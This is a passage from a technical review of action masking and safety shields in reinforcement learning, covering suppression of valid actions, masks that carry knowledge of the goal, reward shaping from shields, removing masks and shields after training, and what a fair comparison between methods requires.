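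*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* derives a bound on this effect. The network describes each state s by a list of features φ(s), and the score of action a is φ(s) · w, where w is a list of weights for that action. In the corridor, "descend" has a negative advantage A(s, a), meaning that it does worse than the policy's average. One update therefore lowers its score at the staircase s* by

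κ = η φ(s*) · E[ π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s) ]

where η is the step size and the average runs over the states the agent visits. Let K be the sum of these reductions over all updates so far. If all n actions start with equal scores, then

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n

The numerator follows from softmax, because lowering a score by K multiplies its exponential by e^(−K). The n comes from the other actions. The expected changes in all the scores add up to zero in every state, so the sum of their exponentials cannot fall below its starting value. With 43 actions and K = 5, the probability of descending is at most 0.00016, compared with 0.023 at the start.

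The bound applies only until the agent first reaches s*, and the action must be invalid in every state visited before then. The features of s* must also overlap with those of the visited states, so that κ is positive. The paper also requires each invalid action to be worse than the best valid one by some margin, but this condition is too weak. Suppose three equally likely actions are worth 1 (the best valid action), 0 (the invalid one) and −4 (a valid but disastrous one). The average is −1, so the invalid action is better than average and the update raises its score. The proof works if the invalid action is worse than the policy's average in every visited state, which is plausible when disasters are rare.

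The suppression that the paper calls exponential is exponential in K, not in training time. Each update adds to K in proportion to the action's current probability, so the additions shrink as the action becomes rarer. If the corridor and the staircase have the same features and the advantage stays constant, e^K grows by at most a roughly constant amount per update, so the bound falls only about as fast as 1 divided by the number of updates.

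Many learners add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. According to the paper, this stops the suppression at a probability of at least

exp( −r_max / (β(1 − γ)) )

where r_max is the largest reward and β the weight of the bonus. With r_max = 1 and common settings of β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this floor is e^(−10,000), so the guarantee is worthless in practice. A larger β raises the floor, but it also makes the agent act more randomly everywhere.

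### Craftax and MiniHack

The paper measured suppression in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which usually only five to eight are valid. "Descend" is valid on a ladder once the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing it in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With the mask, the probability was between about 0.5 and 1. Early in training, unmasked agents chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of steps, about as often as an agent choosing at random.

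The agents eventually recovered. After a billion frames in Craftax, masked and unmasked agents had similar returns:

| Type of network | Craftax return, masked | Craftax return, unmasked | Corridor-5 frames, masked | Corridor-5 frames, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 30.4 | 26.9 | – | – |
| Recurrent | 38.3 | 36.7 | 32 million | 58 million |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 45.6 | 43.9 | 126 million | 168 million |

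The last two columns give the frames needed to reach a return of 1.0 in Corridor-5, a MiniHack task in which the agent must open doors to reach a staircase. The paper reports them as shares of the training run. For the hybrid network, these are 63% with the mask and 84% without it. The results table lists the shares under Corridor-5, where 1.0 is the highest possible return, although the paper's discussion could be read as applying them to Craftax. The mask reduced the frames needed by 45% with the recurrent network and 25% with the hybrid. The recurrent result is more reliable because the hybrid's four runs varied widely.

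The measured probabilities leave little doubt that suppression occurs. It is less clear how much of the delay suppression causes, because masked agents also waste fewer trials. An agent that tried invalid actions but skipped the updates on them would separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one. The Craftax mask also blocks walking into lava, which is possible in the game but deadly, so part of the gain may come from safety knowledge.

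### Rules that contain information about the goal

Some rules, like the ban on re-entering empty rooms in Coin-Collector, steer the agent towards its goal as well as removing pointless actions. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) deliberately built masks of this kind for three business problems.

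In a car factory's paint shop, cars arrive in random order and the agent tries to change paint colours as rarely as possible. It can store each arriving car in one of several lanes or send out the car at the front of a lane. One mask removes impossible moves, such as storing a car in a full lane. Another forces the agent to send out a car of the current colour whenever one is at the front, which is provably optimal. Two more masks encode rules of thumb.

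Agents without a mask reached positive rewards only after 500,000 steps, while those with the mask for impossible moves had them from the first episode. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the unmasked agents lost 10 points for each impossible move. The number of colour changes is a better measure. It generally fell with each added mask. All the masks together roughly halved it with the largest buffer, which had eight lanes for eight cars each, but made almost no difference with a 2 × 2 buffer.

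The second problem shows how much of a solution a mask can contain. An agent must keep a building's electricity use below a limit of 1.24 all day, and may switch off the air conditioning for a quarter of an hour at most three times. It learns only at the end of the day whether it succeeded. An agent that switches off at random half the time uses up its three chances in an hour and a half on average, so it hardly ever sees a success. The mask forbids switching off unless the forecast use is above a threshold:

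| Error in the forecast | No mask, or threshold up to 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

The percentages are the share of 100 test days on which the agent stayed below the limit. A threshold of 1.2 is so close to the limit that the rule is almost the solution itself. The increase from 0% to 100% therefore reflects the designer's knowledge more than the masking technique.

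Such knowledge can also be wrong. In the third problem, an agent orders stock, and the masks keep its orders near or above the amount a standard formula recommends. The formula approaches the best policy as lost sales become more expensive. With uncertain delivery times and costly lost sales, the masks lowered the average cost from 8.31 to 8.11 or 7.93, depending on the mask. With cheap lost sales, they raised it from 3.27 to 3.56 or 3.79. A correct mask for impossible moves cannot cause this harm, because the best policy never needs those moves.

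Safety rules can also contain information about the goal. In the mine, pumping after high water both obeys a rule and avoids a penalty. Georgescu and colleagues found that strictly obeying this rule appeared to speed up learning. Their shielded agents also learned faster than unconstrained ones in Seaquest, where Alshiekh and colleagues had found no difference in scores.

Learning from a fixed set of recorded data isolates the effect of the shield's information, because the agent makes no trials that the shield could save. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded methods needed smaller datasets to reach the same performance as unshielded ones. The paper attributes this to small datasets containing too little information to estimate action values accurately, so the shield makes up for some of what is missing. With enough data, shielded and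 unshielded methods tended to converge to similar results.

### Turning the rules into rewards

A shield built from a safety game already contains a map of the permitted routes, and a designer can use this map to guide the agent. For every safe position g, the program counts the steps Δ(g) on the shortest permitted route to a goal that the designer has described in the same propositions. It then defines a potential

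Φ(g) = c(Δ(g₀) − Δ(g))

where g₀ is the starting position and c is a positive constant. Every step from g to g′ earns an additional reward of γΦ(g′) − Φ(g).

Suppose a car may leave a car park only through an open gate, and the shortest permitted route has three steps: press the button, drive to the gate, drive out. With c = 1, the potential is 0 at the start, 1 after the button and 2 at the gate. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for pressing the button and 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 for driving to the gate. If it waits after pressing the button, it gets 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step instead of only at the exit.

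The additional rewards do not change which policy is best, even if the goal description is incomplete or mistaken. Such a description can still slow the agent down. If the potential is set to zero when the episode ends, the last step earns 0 − 2 = −2, and the discounted total is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. Any other route also gives zero, because each potential is added once and subtracted once.

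Researchers tested the method on a simulated bank adviser that had to recommend a product in as few turns as possible. Six rules came from a real regulatory document. The adviser lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 at the end if it had met the customer's need. A deep Q-network with an ordinary shield still had zero accuracy after 30,000 conversations. An unshielded network learned the task but broke the rules. With both the shield and the additional rewards, the agent obeyed the rules and was about as accurate as the unshielded one.

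In this task the shield hindered learning. Its rules require further steps before a recommendation, so an exploring agent has to get more steps right before it sees a reward. The method had the biggest advantage over the plain shield when there were many rules. In a grid world with four areas to visit in order, an agent using the method also learned faster than both a shielded and an unshielded agent.

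### What happens when the mask is removed

Training with a mask does not directly lower the scores of blocked actions. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the agents chose an invalid unit in 150 of 200 steps. Random choice would have done so in 199, so the agents had learned something about which units they could use. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

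When the mask was removed in Craftax, the return fell to −0.9 with all three networks, the score of an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing. In Corridor-5, the return fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* addresses this by replacing the mask with learned classifiers after training. Each action has a small classifier that shares the policy's features and learns from the true mask whether the action is valid. The loss gives more weight to errors that would change the policy, so classifying "descend" as invalid on a ladder counts for a lot, but misjudging an action the agent would never choose counts for almost nothing.

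With this loss, the hybrid network reached a return of 43.2 in Craftax using predicted masks, compared with 21.2 using a loss without the weighting. The paper reports that doing without the true mask lowered the return by 2%, but this is relative to the 43.9 reached by an agent trained without any mask. With the true mask, the return was 48.8, so using predicted masks instead lowered it by 5.6 points, or 11%. The main benefit is that training avoids the long period of suppression.

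The classifiers were right 99% of the time. If that is an average over all 43 actions, about one mask in three contains an error. Such errors are tolerable when an invalid action does nothing, but not when the mask must prevent collisions. The classifiers also needed correct labels during training, so someone still had to write the rules.

### Switching a safety shield off

Penalties for blocked actions are another way to prepare an agent for life without a shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested them in the two-player Snake game. Some of their shields gave the learner a reward of −100 for each blocked action. After training, each deep Q-network played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

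| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield | 698 | 906 |
| strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents had earned more during training, but when they played without the shield, they lost more games than the agent that had learned from its own crashes. Penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield penalises moves that could lead to a crash several steps later, which makes the danger harder to learn than a crash that follows immediately. When agents had a shield in the final games, how they had trained made almost no difference. If crashes in a simulator do no harm, a designer could train without a shield and add one afterwards.

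Switching the shield off gradually worked better in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023). The agents in this study cannot observe the full state. For example, an agent may see a pursuing robot only when it is near. The program keeps a list of all the states that fit the observations so far, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

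The agents learned with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes in six grid worlds. After 1,000 episodes, Carr and colleagues either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation:

| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
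| switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

While the shield fades out, the agent sometimes takes a forbidden action and receives the negative reward, but most episodes still go well, so it also learns from success. The 27 violations during training understate how often the agent would have broken the rules without a shield, because the shield was still partly active. The 5 afterwards are better evidence of what the agent had learned. Because some violations remained, this approach suits shields that are stricter than necessary, and Carr and colleagues recommend it when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

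The result is consistent with the one from Snake, because the Snake agents never carried out a blocked action during training, while these agents experienced the consequences of some of them.

### What a fair comparison requires

The unshielded baseline should get the same facts as the shield. The Coin-Collector experiment did not do this, but Carr and colleagues did so in part by also giving an unshielded agent the list of possible states. The list helped this agent learn faster, but the shield helped more. When they let the agents observe the full state, even the unshielded ones quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks. In these tasks, then, the shield sped up learning mainly by compensating for missing observations.

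The baseline should also have some access to the rules, for instance through penalties like those that Brorholt and colleagues gave their unshielded agent.

The measured speedup also depends on whether training is counted in steps or episodes. Könighofer and colleagues counted steps because a shielded game of Snake lasts longer at first, so counting games would favour the shield. Some of Carr and colleagues' curves count episodes and therefore have this problem. In their obstacle course, a randomly moving agent crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 with one, so the shielded learner got almost four times as much experience per episode early on. Other learners that Carr and colleagues compared by steps also benefited from the shield, though two types of deep Q-network still struggled to find the best policy.

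Ending an episode when the agent breaks a rule can also handicap the baseline. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tested masks for continuous actions on a simulated two-legged walker with a limit on its power. The environment restarted whenever an unmasked agent exceeded the limit. Without the restarts, unmasked PPO learned only slightly more slowly than one of the masked agents and ended with a slightly higher reward. But only 0.05% of its actions respected the limit, so it was solving an easier problem.

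The gain also depends on how often the shield intervenes. In a task where an agent must evade a robot, Carr and colleagues' shield rarely intervened in a useful way. It raised the chance that random moves reach the goal from about 1% to 8% and improved training only slightly. The method of blocking also matters, since replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmarks.

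Finally, the comparison should include the work of writing the rules. Most learning curves show the agent's steps but not the designer's hours. For Craftax, someone had to write conditions for all 43 actions by hand, including the mana and gem that an enchantment requires. Krasowski and colleagues point out that safety shields also need an expert in verification. This work is most worthwhile when steps are expensive, as on a real robot, or when many agents can use the same rules.

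If the agent has to learn the mask itself, that cost shows up as lost reward. Reboul and colleagues bound it for their setting with exact validity scores. Let B be the bound on the loss from learning the rewards and transitions. Under their assumptions, the total loss over T episodes of H steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

B + H ( min(T, k) + √( (T/2) log(2/δ) ) )

where k is the number of independent directions the agent still has to test. With H = 10, k = 21, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the part due to the mask is about 1,570 points, or 0.16 of a possible 10 points per episode. Most of it is an allowance for bad luck. In their tests, starting from what the agent knew about a similar mask reduced the loss considerably, most of all when the old and new masks were close.
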